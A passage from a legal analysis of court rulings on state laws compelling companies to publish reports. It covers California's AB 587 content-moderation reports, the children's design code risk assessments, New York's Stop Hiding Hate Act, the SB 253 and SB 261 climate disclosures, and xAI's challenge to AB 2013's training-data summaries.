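The panel then gave three reasons for treating the reports as noncommercial. First, they did not fit the core definition of commercial speech, which is speech that proposes a transaction, and California appeared to concede this. The Ninth Circuit had previously extended the definition to solicitations aimed at particular people, contract negotiations, and retail product warnings such as Berkeley's cell-phone notice. The panel reasoned that such speech communicates the terms of an actual or possible deal, whereas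 a company's AB 587 report would express a view about the terms by showing whether the company thought certain content should be defined and prohibited.

The reports also did not meet two of the *Bolger* factors for commercial speech, because they were not advertisements and companies had no economic motive for their content. The state did not dispute Judge Shubb's findings on either point.

The last reason was the most important. The panel accepted that a platform's existing terms and policies may be commercial speech, but it said that the company's "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind". California called the law a transparency measure, and the panel replied, "transparency into what?" Using examples from American politics, the panel said a report might reveal whether a company regards slogans from campus protests as hate speech, or posts about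 election fraud as misinformation.

The state also argued that users might pick a platform partly because of its policy on hate speech, which would seem to make the policy part of the product. The panel answered with a hypothetical law requiring a social media company to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some users would care about that too, but the disclosure could hardly be commercial speech. The example shows that relevance to customers is not enough to make speech commercial. It doesn't quite show why a definition in a company's terms of service, which the company has to publish anyway, stops being commercial when repeated in a report.

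The panel's best argument is that the law made a company "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State". For example, a platform might ban "violent organizations" but never use the word "extremism". To complete the report, it would have to decide whether its rule amounts to a definition of extremism, a judgment that appears nowhere in its terms of service. The argument is much weaker for a platform that already uses the state's words, since it would mostly be copying its existing terms.

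Shubb had followed decisions from the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, but the panel distinguished them by the subject of the required disclosures. Texas and Florida had required platforms to disclose how they moderate content in general, along with some high-level statistics or rule changes, but nothing about particular controversial categories.

### Why the law failed strict scrutiny

The panel applied strict scrutiny because it had classified the reports as noncommercial and California did not contest that the clauses were content-based. It held that the clauses were not narrowly tailored because they required more than consumers needed, without deciding whether informing consumers is a compelling interest.

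The Ninth Circuit panel suggested two less intrusive alternatives. California could require a company to disclose whether it moderates certain categories of speech without having to define them in a public report, or to publish a sample of posts it had removed without explaining why. But the panel added in a footnote that it was not saying either law would be constitutional. Eric Goldman, a law professor who had opposed AB 587, asked in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* how options that might themselves be unconstitutional could count as alternatives. His complaint is fair, because a less restrictive alternative defeats a law on the ground that the legislature should have used it, and a legislature can't be expected to use something the Constitution forbids.

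The opinion therefore gives states little guidance on what they may require companies to disclose. The panel blocked the clause that demanded a company's existing policies on hate speech or disinformation. It left open the clauses about terms of service and general enforcement methods, which mentioned no content category and which neither side had briefed separately.

The tailoring analysis is also less developed than the rest of the opinion. California never argued that AB 587 could survive strict scrutiny, so the panel had no evidence or defense to consider. Another state could offer both, but it would still have to overcome the classification of the reports as noncommercial speech, which the parties fully argued.

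### What the settlement removed and what it left

The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for a preliminary injunction and a ruling on severability, but California settled. The agreement, quoted by Courthouse News, declares that three subdivisions of the reporting section violate the First Amendment "facially and as applied to plaintiff". The state also agreed to pay almost $350,000 of X's legal fees. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the settlement came in January 2025 and the final judgment in March 2025, and the order permanently bars the state from enforcing those subdivisions.

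| Part of AB 587 | What a company had to provide | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Section 22676 | A public posting of its terms of service | In force |
| Section 22677(a)(1) and (2) | Its current terms, and any changes since the last report | In force |
| Section 22677(a)(3) | Whether its terms define each named category, and the definitions | Unconstitutional |
| Section 22677(a)(4)(A) | Its existing policies on those categories | Unconstitutional |
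| Section 22677(a)(4)(B) to (E) | How it uses automated moderation, handles user reports and removes content, and the languages its terms are missing from | In force |
| Section 22677(a)(5) | Statistics on flagged posts | Unconstitutional |

Companies still have to file reports twice a year, but the reports no longer contain the material that attracted supporters to the law. Assemblyman Jesse Gabriel, who wrote AB 587, was "disappointed by the outcome" but glad that important parts had survived, according to the Washington Examiner's *California social media law that drew X ire is partially dismissed*. The attorney general's office said it would enforce the rest of the law.

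In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, Goldman argued that the remaining provisions are also unconstitutional and that any attempt to enforce them would lead companies to bring new challenges to the law as applied to them. The state has some support, however, because courts have upheld transparency requirements covering factual and uncontroversial terms of service, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) observes. The surviving clauses also resemble the Texas and Florida rules that the panel carefully distinguished.

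The parties settled without a trial, so California never tested the Ninth Circuit's prediction that X would win its challenge to AB 587. But the opinion is published, and federal district judges in California have to follow its legal reasoning.

### The children's design code: a duty to assess risk

The same three judges had upheld an injunction against another California reporting duty 19 days before they decided *X Corp.*, in the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024). NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and X, had challenged the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law on children's privacy and safety online.

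AB 587 required companies to report on policies they already had. The design code went further by requiring businesses to assess risks to children. Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a business had to write a "Data Protection Impact Assessment" answering eight questions, including whether the design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, whether targeted advertising could harm them, and whether the service had features meant to keep them using it. The business then had to document any risk of "material detriment" to children and make a timed plan to reduce or remove the risk before children gained access. The attorney general could request a copy of the assessment. Violations could cost $2,500 per child if negligent and $7,500 if intentional.

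California argued that the assessments were incidental to regulating how companies handle children's data, which is conduct. The panel disagreed because this duty mainly made businesses state opinions, whatever the rest of the act did. The state also pointed out that the assessments were confidential, but the panel replied that the First Amendment can apply even when a company speaks only to the government.

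California then suggested that a business could measure a child's chance of seeing harmful material without deciding what was harmful. It gave the example of a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and may start to see more content about them because the service profiles its users. The panel noted that even in this example, a business cannot call this a risk until it has decided which content about eating disorders is harmful, and that is a matter of opinion.

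The panel found that the assessments met none of the *Bolger* factors and applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to speak about controversial issues and act as censors for the state by shielding children from whatever the businesses had identified as harmful. AB 587 did not make companies act as censors, since it left them free to moderate as they liked.

The duty failed because California had other ways to protect children. It could have encouraged companies to offer voluntary content filters, taught families to use them, or relied on existing criminal laws. It could also have required disclosures about data practices and product design without referring to harmful content. Keeping the assessments confidential did not change the outcome. The panel agreed that confidentiality reduced the burden on companies, but said that it might also make the assessments less useful for informing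 the public.

One passage in the opinion is useful to states. A group supporting the law had warned that striking down these assessments would endanger similar requirements elsewhere, including one in California's general consumer privacy act. The panel called the two laws "vastly different in kind". The privacy act requires businesses that handle the personal information of ten million or more consumers a year to report figures such as how many people asked them to delete their data. The panel added that a duty to measure and disclose certain risks created by a company's services "might not create a problem". The design code did create one because the risk in question was children's exposure to disfavored speech.

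The panel did not need that passage to reach its result, and it hedged the passage with "might." It also declined to say whether an assessment limited to the questions about addictive design and sensitive data would be constitutional.

The 2024 decision lifted most of the first injunction, which had covered the whole act. NetChoice then obtained a second injunction against the whole act, and the same Ninth Circuit panel lifted much of it in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* on 12 March 2026. NetChoice had challenged the act's coverage rule and age-estimation requirement on their face without showing the range of situations in which they would apply. The panel kept the block on certain restrictions on data use and on "dark patterns" (manipulative interface designs) because the wording was too vague. The risk assessment was not part of that appeal, and the injunction against it, which the panel had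 upheld in 2024, remained in force.

In a facial challenge, the challenger needs little evidence against a clause that makes every covered company express an opinion, because the clause raises the same problem each time it applies. If a clause mostly governs conduct, it may affect speech only in some cases, and the challenger has to show how often it does.

### New York's law survived its first test

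New York adopted the Stop Hiding Hate Act, its version of AB 587, in December 2024, three months after the Ninth Circuit ruled for X. It applies to companies with more than $100 million in revenue, The Jerusalem Post reported, and covers much the same subjects, including foreign political interference and disinformation.

X sued in June 2025 (*X Corp. v. James*), calling the act another attempt by government to "eliminate" speech it disliked, according to Fortune (2025). The act's sponsors, Brad Hoylman-Sigal and Grace Lee, replied that it asked only for "straightforward information". X's argument about motive would not have helped it much in its California case, because the Ninth Circuit refused to consider whether officials intended to pressure platforms into moderating more. The court did consider the public backlash that a company's report could cause.

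U.S. District Judge John Cronan in Manhattan dismissed X's challenge in August 2026. He considered the required information "purely factual and uncontroversial" (Stempel, 27 August 2026). He also accepted that New York has an interest in helping people make informed decisions about whether to use a platform, and that the reports are reasonably related to that interest. Cronan thus applied Zauderer review, as Shubb had in California.

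Cronan also answered the argument that had persuaded the Ninth Circuit. Every business uses its "discretion, judgment, and opinions" in choosing what to sell, he wrote in a passage quoted by The Jerusalem Post. He compared the high-calorie food at Burger King with the menu at Sweetgreen, a salad chain. A restaurant's menu reflects its owners' opinions about food, but the number of calories in a burger is a fact. By the same logic, a platform's definition of hate speech reflects an opinion, but the statement that the platform uses that definition is a fact about its service.

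This is the central disagreement between the two courts. A sentence such as "our rules define hate speech as attacks based on race or religion" both accurately reports a policy and indicates what the company believes. The Ninth Circuit gave more weight to the belief, while Cronan gave more weight to the report. Cronan's approach suits companies that already have a clear written policy. It is less convincing when a company has to translate its rules into the state's categories, because there is no existing fact to copy. The calorie comparison has a similar limit, since there is no standard measure of extremism as there is for calories.

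An appeal from the dismissal would go to the Second Circuit, which reads *Zauderer* broadly. If that court agreed with Cronan, the two circuits would be in conflict over nearly identical laws, and such a conflict is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court agrees to hear a case.

A state's courts may also be able to save a disclosure law by reading it narrowly, as a dispute over another New York statute shows. In *Volokh v. James*, platforms and a legal blogger challenged the state's Hateful Conduct Law, which concerns how social media networks handle complaints about hateful posts. Mann and Polster (2026), in *A Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct Law*, explain that the Second Circuit asked New York's highest court three questions about the law's meaning. It said the law would probably be constitutional on one reading and unconstitutional on another. In June 2026 a divided state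 court chose the reading likely to save it. State courts have the final word on what a state statute means, so a company that wins by reading a New York law broadly may find that the state's judges read it more narrowly.

### Does the ruling cover only political opinions?

States and companies can each find support in *X Corp.* for their preferred account of how far it reaches.

A state would argue that the decision protects companies only from having to give opinions on political subjects. The panel described the categories as "intensely debated and politically fraught", and its examples all came from partisan arguments. It distinguished the Texas and Florida laws because they did not mention controversial topics, a distinction it would not have needed if every mandatory report were noncommercial. Those laws also required disclosures that were not advertisements and that platforms had no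 obvious commercial reason to make. The passage in *NetChoice* about other kinds of risk report also fits this account. The judges objected to making companies judge *speech*, which a company does not do when it reports a faulty brake or a chemical leak.

A company would argue that the decision covers any report in which the state makes a business assess itself in the state's terms. Two of the panel's three reasons had nothing to do with politics. A report to a state office rarely proposes a transaction, and a business rarely has an economic motive to write one against its will. The panel also rejected the idea that any compelled disclosure about a business's activities is commercial, since the state could then demand almost anything under a lower standard of review. Under *NetChoice*, earning revenue from a service does not make a company's opinions about that service commercial either.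 On this account, a state can't avoid strict scrutiny by choosing a less political subject, because the company still has to form and publish a judgment it never chose to express.

The state's account explains more of what the panel did, especially its treatment of the Texas and Florida laws and its decision to leave AB 587's general clauses alone. But what counts as political may be less settled than that account implies. The panel gave no test for how controversial a subject must be, and a technical question can become partisan within a few years.

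Later rulings point to something between the two. The *xAI* ruling, which Sokhansanj and Arnold contrast with *X Corp.*, treated a mandatory disclosure about training data as commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit ruled on California's climate disclosures on 9 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court refused to block mandatory reporting of companies' own emissions and of emissions from the energy they buy. But it found that requiring reports on climate-related financial risk, and on emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain, probably violates the First Amendment. Businesses other than social media companies can therefore defeat a reporting law. But climate change is also a political subject, so the decision doesn't settle whether a required self-assessment on an uncontroversial subject would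 also fail.

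## Can a state make companies publish assessments of future risk?

The Ninth Circuit thinks a state probably can't require these assessments, at least on a subject as politically divisive as climate change. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, it considered two California laws. One makes large companies report greenhouse gas emissions, and the other makes them publish an assessment of how climate change could harm their finances. The court sided with the challengers on the second law and on part of the first. The challengers had asked for a preliminary injunction, so the court was only predicting who would win.

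### What the two climate laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 7 October 2023. SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, applies to companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above $1 billion. (It is easily confused with SB 53, which State Senator Scott Wiener also wrote.) SB 261, the Climate-Related Financial Risk Act, has a lower revenue threshold of $500 million. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports the court's estimate that roughly 1,971 companies fall under SB 253 and 2,675 under SB 261.

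SB 253 requires a public report every year on three groups of emissions, which accountants call "scopes":

- Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as the gas that a bakery chain burns in its ovens.
- Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys and uses.
- Scope 3 covers the other emissions along the company's value chain, from sources it neither owns nor controls. For the bakery, these include the farms that grow its wheat and the outside haulers that deliver its bread.

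SB 261 requires the company to post a report on its website every two years describing its climate-related financial risk and the measures it has adopted to reduce that risk or adapt to it. The statute defines the risk as a "material risk of harm to immediate and long-term financial outcomes" from two sources. Physical risks include fire, flood and drought, while transition risks come from society's response to climate change, such as a new carbon tax. The bakery might have to assess whether drought will raise the price of flour, whether a carbon tax will make its ovens too expensive to run, and what it plans to do in either case.

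### How the case reached the Ninth Circuit

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued in January 2024 with the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups. The lead defendant, Lauren Sanchez, chairs the California Air Resources Board, which administers both laws. The groups also argued that the federal Clean Air Act preempts the laws and that they violate the dormant commerce clause. Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that the district court narrowed the case to the compelled speech claim. The Ninth Circuit ruled only on that claim.

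Judge Otis Wright in Los Angeles refused to block either law on 13 August 2025, finding that both regulate commercial speech. The Chamber appealed and, because companies had to publish their first SB 261 reports by 1 January 2026, asked the Ninth Circuit to block the laws during the appeal. It made the same request to the Supreme Court on 10 November 2025.

The Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 on 18 November 2025 but left SB 253 in force. The order protected only members of the groups that had sued, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal* notes. The California Chamber of Commerce, one of the plaintiffs, said in *Ninth Circuit Court Pauses Enforcement of Senate Bill 261* (2025) that companies would otherwise have had to engage in speech that "can't be undone". The judges gave no reasons. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins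 Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025) notes that they might have expected the Chamber to win, or simply thought that a pause would do less harm than enforcement. The Chamber then withdrew its request to the Supreme Court, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025).

A three-judge panel heard the appeal on 9 January 2026. King & Spalding reported that Judge Jacqueline Nguyen asked whether California was defending the laws as regulations of conduct that affect speech only incidentally, given that the state already regulates emissions. The judges repeatedly asked both sides how burdensome Scope 3 reporting would be, according to Akin's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*.

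### A company's own emissions

California won on the Scope 1 and 2 emissions disclosures. The court treated them as commercial speech, although an emissions report is not an advertisement and does not propose a sale.

Nguyen's majority opinion reached this result by considering how the disclosures matter to investors. Emissions figures are facts about a company's own operations, and they "bear on capital transactions", in words quoted by WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). High emissions may signal lower returns, so the disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets". The Ninth Circuit already treated warnings to shoppers, such as Berkeley's cell-phone notice, as commercial speech, and the majority extended that treatment to disclosures for investors.

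This is a considerable extension, because a company must report whether or not it is raising money, and SB 253 covers private companies as well as those that sell shares to the public. The reports also share two of the features that made AB 587's reports noncommercial in *X Corp.*, since they are not advertisements and companies have no obvious economic motive to write them. The majority distinguished its recent strict-scrutiny cases by what those laws required companies to say. SB 253 does not make a company accept blame for its emissions, give them moral significance or endorse California's climate policy. That reasoning supports the narrower account of *X Corp.*, in which the main problem was that companies had to give opinions on political subjects.

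The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the disclosures qualified for the more lenient Zauderer review. It accepted two of the three interests California offered as substantial: giving investors accurate information they would otherwise lack, and reducing emissions. It also credited studies showing that emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting.

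With those studies, California had the kind of evidence it had lacked when it defended its ban on gun advertising to minors in *Junior Sports Magazines*. But researchers can measure a reporting mandate's effect only after some government has imposed one, so the first state to require a new kind of disclosure will have a much harder time producing such evidence.

The third interest was preventing misleading speech, and the court found California's evidence for it too weak. The state had argued that some companies mislead consumers by advertising themselves as environmentally responsible. According to Morrison Foerster, the court replied that the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely mislead anyone. It added that a company can use green branding while lobbying against climate legislation without being inherently misleading. This finding would have hurt California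 if the court had read *Zauderer* narrowly, as reserving lenient review for disclosures that correct deception. The court avoided deciding whether to read it that way by upholding the requirement under the harder test.

The Chamber also argued that California should have covered only public companies or estimated emissions itself. The court rejected both arguments. Intermediate scrutiny requires a reasonable fit between a law and its goal, as the Supreme Court held in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), so a state does not have to choose the least restrictive option.

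Judge Mark Bennett dissented from this part of the ruling and would have blocked both laws completely, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). He concurred in the judgment on Scope 3 and SB 261, meaning he accepted the result without necessarily adopting the majority's reasoning.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked for the result that Bennett favored. Its *Opening Brief* (2025) argued that neither law regulates commercial speech, and that *Zauderer* could not support SB 253 because the law does more than supplement something a company has chosen to say. The cases do differ in this respect, since Philip Zauderer had chosen to advertise, while a private company that has never mentioned its emissions has made no statement for the state to supplement. The Chamber also argued that the figures do not concern a product or service being offered,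 and that the disclosures are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

The Chamber argued separately that investors' "curiosity" cannot justify compelled speech, which resembles the Second Circuit's rule about consumer curiosity. The majority's comparison with product warnings rebuts this argument, at least for Scopes 1 and 2, because information about a threat to returns does more than satisfy an investor's curiosity.

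The Chamber also argued that California had earlier disclaimed any purpose of reducing emissions, but the majority accepted emissions reduction as a state interest anyway. A state facing both a free-speech claim and a preemption claim has reason to be careful about how it describes a reporting law's purpose. If it says the law only informs investors, it gives up some of its best evidence, such as the emissions studies, but if it says the law is meant to cut pollution, it strengthens the argument that the law regulates pollution and conflicts with the Clean Air Act.

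### Emissions by suppliers and customers

The court treated Scope 3 reports as noncommercial speech because they concern "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain" (quoted by WilmerHale). It considered that conduct too loosely connected to the reporting company's own operations and capital transactions. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail, even if California's interests were compelling.

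Accuracy was one problem. The bakery does not know how much fertilizer its wheat suppliers used, so it would have to ask them or rely on industry averages and other substitute data. According to Morrison Foerster, the court held that neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement when California could have encouraged voluntary reporting or made its own estimates.

The court had rejected state estimates as an alternative to Scope 1 and 2 reporting but accepted them here, partly because the state has a heavier burden under strict scrutiny. The facts also differ. A company can measure the gas it burns better than the state can, but it may have to guess at a distant supplier's emissions, just as the state would.

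The court also found the link between Scope 3 emissions and investors' decisions "too attenuated", because those emissions affect a company's own risks only remotely. California had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, since the studies it had successfully relied on covered only Scopes 1 and 2.

The ruling is least convincing for companies whose products cause most of their emissions. Under standard accounting rules, the exhaust from a carmaker's cars counts as Scope 3 because customers do the driving. An investor worried about a future fuel tax would care more about that figure than about emissions from the carmaker's factories.

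### Why the risk reports failed

Supporters of SB 261 argued that it required companies to report business facts. Jones, Nahmias and colleagues (2025) wrote *Brief of Amicus Curiae* for a consumer law center at the University of California, Berkeley, an outside supporter of the state. They said the law did not force companies to give opinions on climate change. For example, a bakery with ovens on a flood plain faces a financial risk whatever its owners think about climate policy.

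They also stressed that California had taken the form of the report from the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, a voluntary standard that businesses had helped to design. Their brief cited climate or sustainability reports that Chevron, Meta and Wells Fargo had already published. They argued that large investors need assessments in a standard form to compare companies. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025), an advocacy group, also told the court that the laws served California's interest in giving investors reliable information.

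All three judges nevertheless found that SB 261 would probably fail. The majority held, in passages quoted by WilmerHale, that it compels "subjective ideological assessments" and makes companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question". The judges reached this result even though companies were already publishing such reports voluntarily, which matters for SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they also build on existing voluntary reports.

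The majority distinguished these assessments from reports of past emissions for two reasons, as Morrison Foerster explains. First, a company would have to predict uncertain events such as new legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Second, it would have to make a normative judgment about how climate change should influence its business model and planning. The state also prescribed the framework for these judgments. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit had similarly objected to making companies describe their content moderation in the state's terms.

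The point about normative judgments is the stronger of the two. Suppose the bakery thinks politicians will never adopt a carbon tax and that planning for one would waste money. Saying so in a mandatory public report would mean taking a position in a political argument it might prefer to avoid. If it didn't mention the tax, readers could interpret its silence as a position too.

The point about prediction is harder to defend on its own, because federal securities rules have long required public companies to describe their main risks, which can include lawsuits and new regulation. The court's emphasis on commercial transactions does not clearly distinguish those rules from SB 261. Securities disclosures help people decide whether to buy or sell shares, but the majority also upheld Scope 1 and 2 reporting for private companies, reasoning that the figures bear on capital transactions in general.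 A report on the risk of financial loss seems to bear on those transactions at least as directly. The difference between SB 261 and the emissions reporting law therefore has to rest mainly on the contested judgments that SB 261 requires.

The court classified the reports as noncommercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. Stempel reported that California could have offered companies incentives to disclose risks voluntarily or publicized the disclosures they already make. To lower emissions, it could have regulated them directly. Direct regulation might be far more expensive for a company than writing a report, but a law that limits pollution doesn't make anyone speak, and only burdens on speech matter under the First Amendment test.

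The first two alternatives are weaker because companies with reassuring results have the most reason to volunteer them. A state can pay for more disclosure but may still not hear from the companies that investors most need to know about. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to prove that less restrictive methods would not work, so it would need evidence that voluntary reporting leaves this gap.

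### What the courts still have to decide

The ruling came one day before the first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due and left that deadline in place. Scope 3 reporting was to begin in 2027. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Judge Wright to decide whether, under state law, the Scope 3 requirement is severable from the rest of SB 253. If it is not, an injunction could cover the whole law, including the Scope 1 and 2 reports that the Ninth Circuit had just allowed despite the Chamber's First Amendment challenge.

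California has a good argument that the requirement is severable. The legislature gave Scope 3 a later starting date, so the law could operate for a year without it. The Chamber could reply that lawmakers wanted a full account of each company's emissions and would not have passed a law that required only part of one. The legislature's wishes are important under California's severability test.

The courts have not made a final ruling on the First Amendment claims. California could still look for evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions or that investors use the figures. Stempel reported that Daryl Joseffer, head of the Chamber's litigation arm, said it would seek permanent injunctions.

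Either side could also ask a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal. WilmerHale put the deadline at around 23 November 2026 and considered further review likely because the panel was divided. The Dispute Index, updated on that date, listed rehearing as still available to either side but showed no petition for rehearing or for Supreme Court review. The normal deadline for a Supreme Court petition would fall in early February 2027, but a timely request for rehearing would postpone it.

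### Where the court drew its lines

The majority's reasoning depended on whose conduct a report describes, whether it records the past or predicts the future, and whether it states facts or contested judgments.

| Required report | Whose conduct | Record or prediction | Fact or contested judgment | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 | The company's own, including its energy use | Record | Fact | Valid under intermediate scrutiny |
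| Scope 3 | Suppliers, customers and others | Record, often estimated | Fact, of doubtful accuracy | Invalid under strict scrutiny |
| SB 261 risk report | The company's own plans and exposure to outside events | Largely prediction | Contested judgment | Invalid under strict scrutiny |

The line between a company's own conduct and other people's is not always clear. The court treated Scope 2 emissions as part of the customer's operations, although they usually come from a power plant that someone else owns. Buying and using the electricity was evidently a close enough connection, but buying wheat was not, even though the bakery chooses its flour as freely as its electricity supplier, and perhaps more freely.

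Scope 3 also shows that a report can fall outside commercial speech even if it contains no opinion. The bakery's figure for its suppliers' emissions might be a poor estimate, but it would not express a view about climate policy. The court required strict scrutiny because the subject was too distant from the company's business.

SB 261 is harder to generalize from because it combined predictions with political judgments, and the court objected to both. A state might instead require a dam's owner to publish the chance that the dam will fail in the next ten years. Engineers might disagree about that prediction, but the owner would not have to take a position on climate policy or any other political question. The majority's concern about speculation would count against such a law, but its concern about "value-laden" judgments would hardly apply. The Ninth Circuit's 2024 *NetChoice* opinion gives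 the state some support in its hedged passage about other kinds of risk report. But no holding in *Sanchez* decides whether a prediction without a political judgment is commercial speech.

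## Can a state make AI developers describe their training data?

So far a state can, at least while the description can stay general. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. A federal judge refused to block it in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

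*xAI v. Bonta* is the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court, according to Swift's *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (2026). The company is now called SpaceXAI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, but the court papers still call it xAI. California's climate-risk law ran into legal trouble because it made companies predict the future and take positions on policy. AB 2013 mostly covers what a developer has already done to build its own product, so a state that lost this case would struggle to defend almost any law requiring public disclosures about AI.

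### What AB 2013 requires and what xAI published

AB 2013 became law in September 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems, free or paid, released to Californians since 1 January 2022, and requires developers to post a new summary with each substantial update. Unlike SB 53, it has no revenue threshold and no provision for redacting trade secrets.

The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve topics:

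- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data, and when it first used them.
- **Content:** the types of data points, how many there are, and whether the datasets include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent.
- **Use:** how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data (data generated artificially for training).

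Developers can give the size of a dataset as a range, or as an estimate if the dataset keeps changing. They don't have to list individual works. Popular AI points out that an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on a particular drawing might find a source and a collection period to investigate, but not the drawing itself.

The law sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to do so.

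xAI sued on 29 December 2025. Its own summary appeared in a document dated the next day, the same one that contains its safety framework. The summary names broad groups of data, including public internet data and material from third parties. In a footnote to xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company called this a precaution that revealed no trade secrets, and said California might still find it insufficient. OpenAI's summary is similarly general. It groups the data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives a start date of around 2018. Anthropic has posted a summary too, and neither company has sued, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026).

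The dispute is therefore mainly about how much more California could demand. If a page or two of broad categories is enough, xAI has already complied and lost little, but the burden is far greater if the state can require named sources and detailed methods.

### Judge Bernal's ruling

xAI argued that AB 2013 had to survive strict scrutiny because it makes a company speak about subjects the state has chosen, even if the required statements are facts. Its most useful precedent was *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what percentage of their past collections had actually gone to charity, and the Supreme Court struck the requirement down. A percentage is as factual as a count of data points. But the Court regarded an appeal for charity as fully protected speech, and North Carolina had inserted its disclosure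 into that appeal. A developer that posts a summary on its website doesn't have to interrupt anything else it wants to say.

Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California denied a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal found that the training data summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose among AI models. For example, someone who wants medical answers might reasonably ask whether a developer trained its model on medical data. Some people might use the summaries to avoid models they suspect of political bias, but Bernal considered that a legitimate use and only one of many.

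He relied partly on *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a Ninth Circuit case about an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report price information. The appeals court had recognized that the *Bolger* factors work poorly when a company speaks only because the law requires it.

Bernal then applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* review. He said he "might be inclined" to find the disclosures factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, but that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Intermediate scrutiny is harder for California to satisfy than the test Ninth Circuit precedent seems to require, because *CTIA*, which binds district judges in California, did not limit *Zauderer* review to deception.

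Applying intermediate scrutiny, Bernal thought it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he also thought later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the state had demanded more than it needed. xAI had therefore shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

That conclusion can be challenged because Bernal resolved the uncertainty against xAI. The state has to justify a law that burdens speech even at this early stage, so a gap in the evidence should ordinarily count against California. The state's best response is that it needs almost no evidence, since requiring facts about a product obviously informs people about it. It would still have to show that the twelve topics go no further than necessary.

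Bernal also rejected xAI's claim that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, at least in the general form xAI presented.

### Does the law target a viewpoint?

Courts are especially hostile to laws that favor one opinion over another, and xAI argued that AB 2013 does this in two ways.

First, the law exempts three kinds of system: those used solely for security and integrity, those used solely to operate aircraft, and those developed for national security or defense and available only to a federal entity. xAI said California had decided that some ideas were important enough to keep secret but others, such as the training data for a creative-writing model, were not. Sokhansanj rightly considered this argument weak, because the exemptions depend on what a system does, and an aircraft control system doesn't represent an opinion that California favors. At least two of the exemptions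 also fit a law meant to inform ordinary consumers, since few of them choose among aircraft or military systems.

xAI had more to work with in the legislative history. A Senate analysis of the bill said that transparency about training data "helps identify and mitigate biases". xAI argued that California was trying to change what models say by exposing the data behind them, and cited the Supreme Court's statement in *Moody* that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance.

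Bernal answered that a harsher phrase xAI had quoted, about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", came from a labor federation that supported the bill. He also said that nothing in the statute suggested a plan to influence what models produce. His first answer was incomplete, because the Senate's own explanation of the bill included the milder statement about mitigating biases.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST, 2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, tried to fill the gap by treating bias as a technical fault. A traffic model trained only on weekday commutes will be wrong about weekends, and a diagnostic model trained only on older patients may miss disease in younger ones. Those are good examples, but "bias" can also mean political slant. xAI itself uses the word that way when it publishes results from political-bias tests on its models.

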